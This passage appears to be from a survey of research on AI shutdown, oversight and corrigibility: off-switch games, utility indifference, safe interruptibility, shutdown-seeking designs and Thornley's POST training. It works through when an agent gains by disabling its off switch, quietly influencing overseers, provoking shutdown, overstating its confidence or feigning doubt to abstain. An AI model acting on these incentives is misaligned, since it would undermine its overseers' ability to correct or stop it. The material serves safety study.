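The agent does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The average result is then (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, where a user who knew only the version would have stopped a deletion worth 3. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2.

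Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less when the user is better informed. In a second version of the example, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code has two equally likely types.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always wait, and the average result is 1. If the user can see the full number, the agent should run code A at once and wait only with code B, which gives an average of about 1.33, compared with about 1.17 if it always waited.

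An agent can convey information by waiting for the user's answer. If it waits only when it has code B, a user who sees it waiting knows which code it has. This helps only if the user can tell version 1.0, where code B is harmful, from version 1.1, where it is useful. If the user can, the agent gains by asking only when it has code B.

Garber and colleagues find that an agent can always defer to a person without loss if the person knows everything the agent knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving either side more information never makes the best achievable result worse, but it may make the agent defer more or less. However, giving the person more information can make the result worse if the person ignores what the agent's decision to defer implies.

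Avoiding the switch benefits the user in these examples, as measured by the game's payoff function. Garber and colleagues find this concerning because a payoff function may leave out some of what a person wants. An agent may also overrate its private information. In the file example, an agent that mistook modern code for legacy code would run it without asking, losing 5 on version 1.0.

### The Oversight Game

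All of these games assume that the agent loses nothing by asking. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on this assumption. In the earlier example with 95% confidence, waiting gains the agent at most 0.25, so an agent that would lose more than this by asking should not ask even a person who is never wrong.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes a penalty for asking and extends the interaction over many steps. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action and chooses either to play, which means going ahead, or to ask. At the same time, the person chooses either to trust or to oversee. The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

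Overman and Bayati give two conditions under which more autonomy for the agent can't harm the person. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that the long-run value to each side has the form

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy

person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy,

where Φ is the same quantity in both. The second condition is that the person's extra term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, this means that the person does not benefit from questions for their own sake.

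Suppose the agent gains by playing in a situation where it used to ask. The person's policy hasn't changed, so neither has the agent's extra term, and the gain must come from a rise in Φ. The person's value then rises by at least as much, because the person's extra term can't fall.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. But the theorem is then nearly trivial, because anything that raises the agent's value raises the person's by definition. The hard part is building an agent that actually pursues this reward.

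They also consider the case where the agent's and the person's rewards are only approximately the same. If each differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can leave the person worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in their first experiment is only 50, so even a small difference in rewards makes the guarantee weak.

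In that experiment, the researchers placed lava at three points on a simulated agent's usual route after it had learned to cross a grid. They kept its route-finding policy fixed and trained only the choices of when to ask and when to oversee. The overseer did not know the way to the goal, and an intervention replaced the agent's move with a random one that avoided the lava. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

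The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives unclear instructions, such as a request to place a user's first cryptocurrency trade without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one to act as the agent and the other as the person.

| | Agent asks | "Person" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
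| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The two models learned to coordinate without exchanging messages. The result is weaker evidence about real supervision because the "person" was a model trained on the same reward as the agent. The researchers had also marked in advance which steps were risky, and the rules of the simulation made a step safe whenever the agent asked and its partner oversaw. A real supervisor gets tired, has other priorities and can approve a bad action even after reviewing it.

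### Questions that work as warnings

A person may also ignore an agent's question because they do not realise what it implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the choices from the Oversight Game but gives each side private information. The person knows how much each outcome matters to them, and the agent knows whether its proposed action is dangerous.

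In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab for an item on a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The grab has a payoff of 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of danger at 30%. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't lower it.

To the operator, the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who does not treat the question as evidence will therefore let the robot continue even if it asks. The robot expects this, so it gains nothing by asking and makes the grab even though it knows the bracket is broken. The operator would intervene only if they already thought the chance of danger was above about 34%.

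The result is different if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then tells the operator that the bracket is broken, and the operator stops the robot. In this case, the robot should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator is someone who would want to prevent the accident. This threshold does not depend on how likely the operator thought danger was. If the chance is 50%, the policy improves the average result by

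0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

Over repeated rounds, an operator who ignores questions may learn from accidents. With a broken bracket, 90% of grabs topple the stack or drop the item. This never happens with a sound bracket, so the operator usually needs only one accident to learn. If the operator ignores a question at first but takes it into account from the next round on, asking now may let the robot avoid even that accident in later rounds. Asking now is then better than never asking if the chance that the operator would want to stop the robot exceeds the 12% threshold divided by the discount factor, or about 13% if that factor is 0.9.

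Tong suggests making questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. If an agent asks for confirmation of nearly everything, as GPT-4o did when prompted to be careful, its supervisor can't tell which questions are warnings. Unnecessary questions do no harm in the off-switch game, because the person examines every proposal correctly and without effort. But a supervisor who judges a proposal partly by whether the agent asked about it will learn less from each question if the agent asks too often.

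## How payoffs for stopping create incentives to resist or seek it

In the off-switch game, an agent defers because the person's decision improves an outcome they both want. But an agent may instead have a payoff of its own, such as a score for finished tasks, and anyone who stops it changes that payoff. Suppose continuing is worth *V* to the agent, being stopped is worth *s*, and someone will stop it with probability *h*. The agent then expects

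(1 − *h*) × *V* + *h* × *s*.

Suppose an agent receives a payoff of *V* if it is not stopped and *s* if it is, and that it is stopped with probability *h*. Lowering *h* raises its expected payoff by the size of the reduction multiplied by (*V* − *s*). With *V* = 10, *s* = 0 and *h* = 0.2, the agent expects 8. Without the off switch it would expect 10, so it gains by removing the switch if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 2. If *s* were 15 instead, the agent would expect 11 with the switch in place, and it would gain 4 by making sure that someone stopped it.

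Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that an agent will accept a worse result on its task to make shutdown less likely if the payoff for shutdown is low enough, and to make shutdown more likely if the payoff is high enough. Suppose tampering with the switch lowers *V* from 10 to 9 and cuts *h* from 0.2 to zero, while alarming the operators also lowers *V* to 9 but raises *h* to 0.6. The agent tampers if *s* is below 5 and alarms its operators if *s* is above 11. Between 5 and 11 it does neither, but this range shrinks as the two actions lower *V* by less. If they didn't lower *V* at all, the agent would have no incentive to do either only at *s* = 10.

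A high payoff for shutdown may be as dangerous as a low one, because an agent that can't reach its own off switch might do something harmful to get people to press it.

No fixed payoff for being interrupted stays right for long, because *V*, the agent's continuation value, changes as evidence comes in. An agent whose tests have just passed has more to lose from an interruption than it had a minute earlier. The incentive to provoke an interruption is easier to remove. If the payoff for being interrupted is no higher than the payoff for halting, the agent gains nothing by provoking an interruption instead of halting.

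### Override as a cost under almost any goal

It may seem that an agent with a harmless goal would have no reason to resist people. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that human override is a cost under almost any goal. If people override the agent with probability *v*, and an override costs it *L* on average, its expected success falls by

*d* = *v* × *L*.

In the example above this is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the value of removing the switch. The content of the goal does not appear in the formula. Clark concedes that the claim is "nearly analytic" once its conditions are stated, so most of the disagreement will be about when those conditions hold. There are three main exceptions:

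- An agent may expect overrides to correct its goal or catch its mistakes, as in the off-switch game. It can then value being overridden.
- An agent may have incomplete preferences, which means that it does not rank every pair of outcomes. The formula assumes that it does.
- A goal may not need the agent to keep running, for example if the agent can delegate the work or start a process that continues without it.

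A goal that requires human welfare only partly removes the incentive to resist being stopped. It gives the agent a reason not to remove people, but doesn't discourage it from weakening their ability to override it. The agent could make itself indispensable, or influence its overseers so that they never intervene.

Clark estimates that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people hold this power over frontier AI. If the goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating all the overseers would reduce the total by at most about 2.5 millionths, even if it destroyed everything of value in their lives. The headcount is a rough assumption, and the comparison assumes that the most the goal can achieve equals the population's total welfare. The result changes if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if everyone the AI affects is worse off when nobody can really control it.

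An incentive leads to action only if some available action is worth its cost. Clark calculates the net gain from trying to weaken human control as

*q* × Δ − *c* − *p* × (*d*′ − *d*),

where *q* is the chance of success, Δ is how much of *d* the agent then recovers, *c* is the cost of trying, *p* is the chance that the attempt provokes an override, and *d*′ is the loss if it does. In the running example, *d* is 2 and *d*′ is 10. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch costs 0.1, succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to certain shutdown. The net gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3.1, so the agent should leave the switch alone unless its chance of success is above 81%.

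Suppose the agent instead tries to reassure its overseers. This lowers its payoff by 0.05, has a 50% chance of halving the risk of override, and provokes an override 5% of the time. The net gain is 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.05. A threat of shutdown that deters open tampering may therefore fail to deter quiet influence. These numbers are illustrative. Clark's argument gives the direction of the incentive, but the size of the incentive depends on quantities nobody can yet measure.

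### Charges and payments for escalating

The same reasoning applies when an agent decides for itself whether to escalate. The earlier rule for deferring to a person included a penalty for asking, which distorts the decision unless it equals the real burden of asking and the agent also bears the full loss from errors.

The earlier reviewer is right 95% of the time. Asking costs 0.10 and an error costs 1, so the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 85%. If a developer charges the agent 0.40 per question instead of 0.10, to discourage needless questions, the agent's threshold falls to 55%. The operator might respond by sending every case with a stated confidence below 85% to the reviewer. An agent that is 70% confident then expects to lose 0.30 by acting and 0.45 by escalating, so under this charge it gains 0.15 by overstating its confidence.

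Rewarding an agent for escalating gives it an incentive to claim doubt it does not have. If each escalation earns the agent 0.20, escalating is worth 0.15 after allowing for the reviewer's errors, while acting is worth at most zero. The agent therefore does better to escalate even when it is certain of the answer, and any reward above 0.05 has this effect.

Rewarding an agent only for questions about cases that really are unclear would not solve the problem, because the agent could keep a case unclear by skipping the check that would settle it. Rewarding justified abstention has the same weakness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and a justified abstention earns 0.70. An agent with a 60% chance of success would earn 0.60 on average by answering, so it gains 0.10 if it can find an excuse to abstain, such as a policy that could be read as forbidding the task.

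These effects of rewarding or penalizing escalation and abstention are deduced from the agent's payoffs. The incentive to avoid interruption also has experimental support, since a simulated agent learned to disable its off switch.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

The formula suggests an obvious remedy, which is to set *s* equal to *V*. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. If the AI loses anything by being destroyed, it has a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong therefore ties the explosion to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, and changes the AI's utility in every world where X happens:

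new utility = old utility − average utility if X happens + average utility if X does not happen.

Both averages cover only worlds with the same history up to X. In the running example, the agent gets 10 extra if someone stops it, so its expected payoff is 10 whatever the value of *h*. Armstrong proves that the probability of X no longer affects what the AI does beforehand. The developers need to be able to change the AI's utility function, but they do not need to understand what the AI values.

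Soares and colleagues apply this method to a shutdown button. Armstrong wanted an event with a fixed probability, but an agent may be able to influence whether someone presses a button. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and before that it will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues find that the method fails in two serious ways.

The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Including code that makes the machines obey the button would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, while omitting that code would lower the utility of a shutdown by 1,000. Compensation cancels the loss of 1,000, so the agent omits the code to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss.

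The agent also gains by arranging for someone or something to press the button whenever it gets bad news. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the expected payoff is 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The average payoff without a press is then 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation on tails. Building the arm therefore raises its expected payoff from 5 to 10 without changing the odds of the toss. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit itself to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that people would press the button.

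Soares and colleagues think calculating the compensation differently might solve the coin problem, but they consider the neglected button harder to fix. They report that another version of Armstrong's method avoids that second problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

Compensation also has to change with the agent's prospects. If continuing is worth 10 and the developers compensate the agent as if it were worth 8, the agent still gains 0.4 by removing a 20% chance of shutdown. For escalation, exact compensation would give the agent the payoff it expected from acting alone, so it would gain nothing by either hiding its doubt or asking.

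### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, the operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though the operator only meant to keep it dry.

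Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it comes to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choice of action, not as part of the environment. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action by repeatedly moving the old estimate towards a target:

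Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is the discount factor. Once outside, the robot can carry in a box, worth 1, or return with nothing, worth 0, which is what an interruption forces it to do. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best next action even when the operator prevents it. Sarsa averages over what actually happens and values going outside at 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change that makes the target use an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

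Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a repaired version of Sarsa are safely interruptible in the limit. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, which constant interruptions could prevent. The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, though fewer and fewer over time. Under one schedule that the proof allows, it would still ignore about 7% of them at the millionth step. A developer can choose a lower rate, but the agent may then take longer to learn about situations where people usually interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible.

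*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the difference in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Its route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the 100-step limit. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. An interrupted run scores −100 and a successful one somewhat less than 50, so by the formula above, disabling the interruption is worth roughly 70 points and requires a detour of a few steps.

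The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the behaviour it is currently following, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a more elaborate form of Q-learning, did not, but this depended on how the software recorded interruptions. When an interruption replaced the agent's move, the program had to record the move that took place, not the one the agent had proposed. Otherwise Rainbow would have learned that its own move often fails in that square, and would have treated the interruption as part of how the corridor works. The results, which exclude the worst quarter of the training runs, confirm the theory in one very simple world.

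A method that keeps one agent interruptible can fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is very close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this prevents the interruptions that slow it down. Adam then becomes too afraid to brake even on a snowy road, although his brake still works.

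Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a rule like Q-learning is enough if every agent sees what the others did and learns the value of each combination of actions. If an agent sees only its own actions, another agent's interruption looks like a change in the results of its own behaviour, and the guarantee fails even in very simple games. The guarantee holds again if the agents can detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their training.

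### Planning around interruptions

An agent that has not learned to avoid interruptions may still plan to avoid them. Suppose it can predict people's behavior and has read that its operator switches it off when costs run high. It can calculate that disabling the switch is worth *h* × (*V* − *s*) even if it has never been interrupted. Safe interruptibility protects against this only if the agent also ignores future interruptions when planning.

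An agent that ignores interruptions when it plans may do avoidable damage. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that its operators interrupt for an hour at 2 am every night. It should not resist, but it should prepare so that the interruption does as little damage as possible. Suppose a database update takes 30 minutes and leaves the database unusable if it stops halfway. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it may start the update at 1:45. Waiting until 3:00 would be better, but cancelling the interruption would be worse. Operators want the agent to plan its tasks around the schedule without changing the schedule. Orseau and Armstrong say this may require a completely different solution.

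Compensation has the same drawback. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, a compensated agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure nobody will press it. In the earlier flight example, the possibility of being stopped between the two steps would give such an agent no reason to book the new seat before cancelling the old one.

### Agents that seek shutdown

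A few researchers propose deliberately making *s* larger than *V*. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, then putting obstacles in its way. For example, its developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer to open the safe once the AI has done enough useful work. The AI would have to do the work unless it learned to break the codes, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down. The goal therefore also acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

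Goldstein and Robinson also think that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing, and that it gives an AI less reason to keep gathering resources after it has succeeded. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it may keep checking and making more, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything further.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops the idea into a failsafe that developers could add to other safety methods. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal, if it can't, is to be helpful. It runs inside two sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the rest of the world. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out. They put an off switch directly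 outside the inner one. For example, if they are worried about unrestricted internet access, they could set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. The failsafe doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the AI has become dangerous or deciding to give up its benefits.

The main objection follows from Soares and colleagues' result about high payoffs. If the AI can't reach the switch, it may provoke people into using it. A commenter on a 2023 draft of Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* pointed out that for hard tasks, such as automating research, causing a catastrophe may be much easier than succeeding. Another commenter replied that people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The answer was that most AIs have a reason not to make threats, because people may respond by switching them off, whereas shutdown is this AI's goal.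 Shutting the AI down at once would probably keep the harm small, but it would also give the AI an easy way to avoid its work.

In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the AI would shut down. In the published version, they treat manipulation as a problem in designing the obstacles. One suggestion is a slow shutdown, in which operators reduce a misbehaving AI's computing power until it can barely run, so that doing the task becomes the quicker way to reach its goal. In the formula, this lowers *s* for shutdowns that the AI provokes. It works only if the operators recognise the provocation and act before the harm is serious.

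Goldstein and Robinson also say that developers can learn from each failure and improve the obstacles. This is reasonable if the AI's first provocation is a batch of disturbing pictures, as in their example, but not if it is an attack on a power grid. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process and then deploying AIs with different goals, which gives up the tripwire after deployment. They accept that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist having its shutdown goal removed.

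Conitzer raises further concerns about how the AI might go about shutting down. It could choose a destructive method, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Today's language models also do not simply pursue whatever goal a prompt gives them, so a model trained to complete every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. Another commenter on the draft observed that it is unclear what shutting "itself" down would mean for a model that runs as many copies at once.

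Some of the risk comes from the developers. If an AI gets out of the inner sandbox and shuts itself down, they may restart it with a stronger sandbox to get their product back. Conitzer warns that doing this without first studying what happened would make the failsafe pointless. Another risk is that the AI works well for years and people come to depend on it. It may then find a way to shut itself down when they can no longer manage without it.

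## Designs that remove the agent's stake in shutdown

Compensating an agent for shutdown works only if the compensation always matches the value of continuing. Two families of designs try to make that comparison irrelevant, one by treating obedience as a requirement that no gain on the task can outweigh, and the other by training the agent to have no preference about when it is shut down.

### Obedience as a constraint

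Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider an agent that acts, may then receive a request to shut down, and decides how to respond. Shutdown counts only if any other agents it has created stop too. They call the agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would be better off on average if the agent stopped.
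- Caution: on average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than some neutral baseline.

An agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and it obeys. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is harmless because the agent is cautious.

The caution condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. An agent that cancels a user's flight before booking another would fail this condition if it were likely enough to be shut down between the two steps, leaving the user stranded. Vigilance is partly the agent's responsibility, because the agent must not deceive the person or hide what they need to know. The conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving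 it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the benefit outweighs the harm.

An agent can also do well without obeying, if it guesses correctly when the user wants it to stop. One chatbot in the paper manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they tell it, yet shuts down exactly when shutdown would make them better off. This works only while the users' wishes stay the same. If they come to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot harms them, but a chatbot that follows instructions without manipulating them does not.

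Carey and Everitt's algorithm adds the three conditions to an ordinary task:

maximise E[task reward]

subject to P(person is vigilant) = 1, P(agent shuts down if asked) = 1, and E[benefit to the person if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0.

If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns the best one that does. The hard part is that the agent must already know what counts as shutdown, which is not obvious for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other programs. Vigilance and caution also depend on what really benefits the person, so an agent that could check them exactly would know enough to pursue the person's interests directly and would need instructions much less.

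Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the agent's plan in front of the person and penalties for large and irreversible side effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the proof requires the person to be vigilant with certainty.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the need to know the person's interests by scoring the agent's behaviour in five ways:

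1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: minus any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact.
5. The task: an ordinary payoff with a fixed upper and lower limit.

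The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower score can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task pays between −1 and 1, and side effects score either 0 or −1. Weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are then enough. Acting without waiting costs the agent 16 points on deference, and the most it could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 13. (Waiting leaves the switch as it was, so the second score gives no reason to act.)

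Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game this agent always waits, even if each side has private information and the person makes mistakes. In the file-deletion example, always waiting gave a worse result when the agent stayed silent. But Nayebi's agent can send messages, and its task score gives it a reason to tell the user which code it has. The disadvantage is that a person has to consider every action.

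The guarantee weakens when the agent has learned the scores imperfectly. Suppose that, with the weights above, the learned total is wrong by at most 0.01 and the agent's plan scores at most 0.01 below the best one. Nayebi's bound then limits the chance that the agent acts without waiting, lies or causes an avoidable side effect to about 8%. Multiplying every weight by ten would not lower this limit if the errors also grew tenfold.

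Because the second score penalises any change, an agent that repaired a broken switch would lose as many points as one that broke a working switch. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair safety measures, so a penalty only for reducing access seems better.

Finite weights work here because the task payoff has a limit. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that following a shutdown instruction should have infinitely more weight than the task. If an agent adds the two values together, a valuable enough task will outweigh the instruction. They propose a lexicographic order, in which the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie.

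Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning no number of small gains on the task is worth as much as one act of obedience. The value of shutting down must also depend on what the person has said, since the agent should shut down when told to and stay on otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues note that this pattern would be hard for an agent to learn from examples of people's preferences.

### When every action carries some risk

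A strict ranking is the extreme case of the multiplier that turned a limit on risk into a penalty. If the penalty for a failed off switch is 1,000, the agent will accept an extra 0.1% risk of failure for any gain above 1. If the penalty is a million, the gain must exceed 1,000 to justify the same risk. Under a strict ranking, the penalty has no upper bound, so no gain justifies any extra risk.

An agent that strictly ranks the safety of its shutdown switch above its task may never do the task. This follows from the two papers, though neither reports it as a finding. Suppose the agent maintains servers, one of which carries the shutdown signal. If the agent does nothing, the signal has a 10 in a million chance of failing. Installing a security update worth 100 raises that chance to 11 in a million, so the agent doesn't install it. If checking a cable all day would lower the chance to 9 in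 a million, the agent will do that instead. Exact ties between such probabilities are rare, so the task hardly ever affects the decision. Carey and Everitt's algorithm has a similar problem, because if every policy carries some risk of disobedience, none satisfies the constraints.

If the developer tells the agent to treat very small risks as zero, the agent could take 10,000 actions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, for a total risk of about 1%. A limit on the total would prevent this, but the agent would then have to divide the allowed risk among its actions, which again gives risk a finite weight in its decisions.

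A strict ranking is more practical for an instruction that someone has already given. The agent can usually tell whether an action would defy it, and many actions would not. Those actions tie, so the agent can choose among them by how well they serve the task.

### Thornley's theorems

The second family of designs starts from two results that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. As Benavoli and colleagues summarize them, the first is that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

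Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the first result. Most are standard consistency requirements, and one is that the agent plans by backward induction, as an optimal stopper does. Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. As in the off-switch game, a request to shut down is evidence about the agent's plan, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also mind defying the request. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

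This is a fair limit on what the theorem shows about agents that care what people want. But Thornley's proposed solution is for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes it as a third line of defence, after training the agent to do what people want and training it not to resist shutdown.

The second result holds because small changes can break exact indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, where a trajectory is everything the agent does before shutdown. If the long one improves even slightly, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown, and if the short one improves, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown. Compensation is meant to keep the two exactly balanced, while Thornley tries to make the lack of preference less sensitive to such changes.

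### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Some everyday preferences are robust in this way. Thornley's example is a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still picks at random when the mint has chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. These preferences are incomplete, so no single scale of value can represent them.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), so that an agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

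Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent in the real world never chooses between fixed shutdown times, because shutdown might come early or late whatever it does. Its actions change only the probabilities. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference among a set of outcomes will not give anything up to make some of them more likely, just as someone who likes five flavours of ice cream equally won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.

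Together these points imply what Thornley calls neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses the first option. Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance in earlier work. In the next table, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

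| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares 1 paperclip with 0 and 3 with 2, so it allows shutdown, even though people would not want it to have this goal.

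Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one, as with most investments. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent ranks options by

sum over lengths *l* of w(*l*) × E[utility | option, shutdown after *l* steps].

An ordinary agent would weight each length by its probability given the option. Here the weights w(*l*) are the same for every option, and developers set them during training. The agent therefore acts as if it could not affect when shutdown comes. If one option earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while another earns nothing immediately and 3 later, an agent with equal weights prefers the second.

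Unlike a compensated agent, a neutral agent can prepare for being stopped. If the weights allow for a shutdown halfway through rebooking a flight, the agent has a reason to book the new seat before cancelling the old one. However, the weights as defined do not change with new information, so if operators announce that they will probably shut the agent down at noon, noon gets no more weight than before.

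Causal indifference, a 2016 proposal that Carey and Everitt analyse, uses fixed weights in a similar way. The agent adds the payoff it would get if someone pressed the button to the payoff it would get if nobody did, and ignores its own influence on which happens. In the building-site example, the agent would therefore include the code that makes the machines obey the button. But causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the person properly informed.

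### Training with DReST

Developers can train for POST with a method called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same situation many times in a row, and its reward for choosing a length falls the more often it has already chosen that length. On attempt *i*, the reward is

d^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length),

where *d* is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose *d* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one on its first four attempts. On the fifth, a perfect score earns 0.81 for the long trajectory and about 1.23 for the short one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random and then do as well as it can.

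Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested DReST on simple agents moving around a small grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their trajectories and pursue their goal well at each length, which showed that the reward works as intended. However, they learned a separate response to each situation and did not have to generalise.

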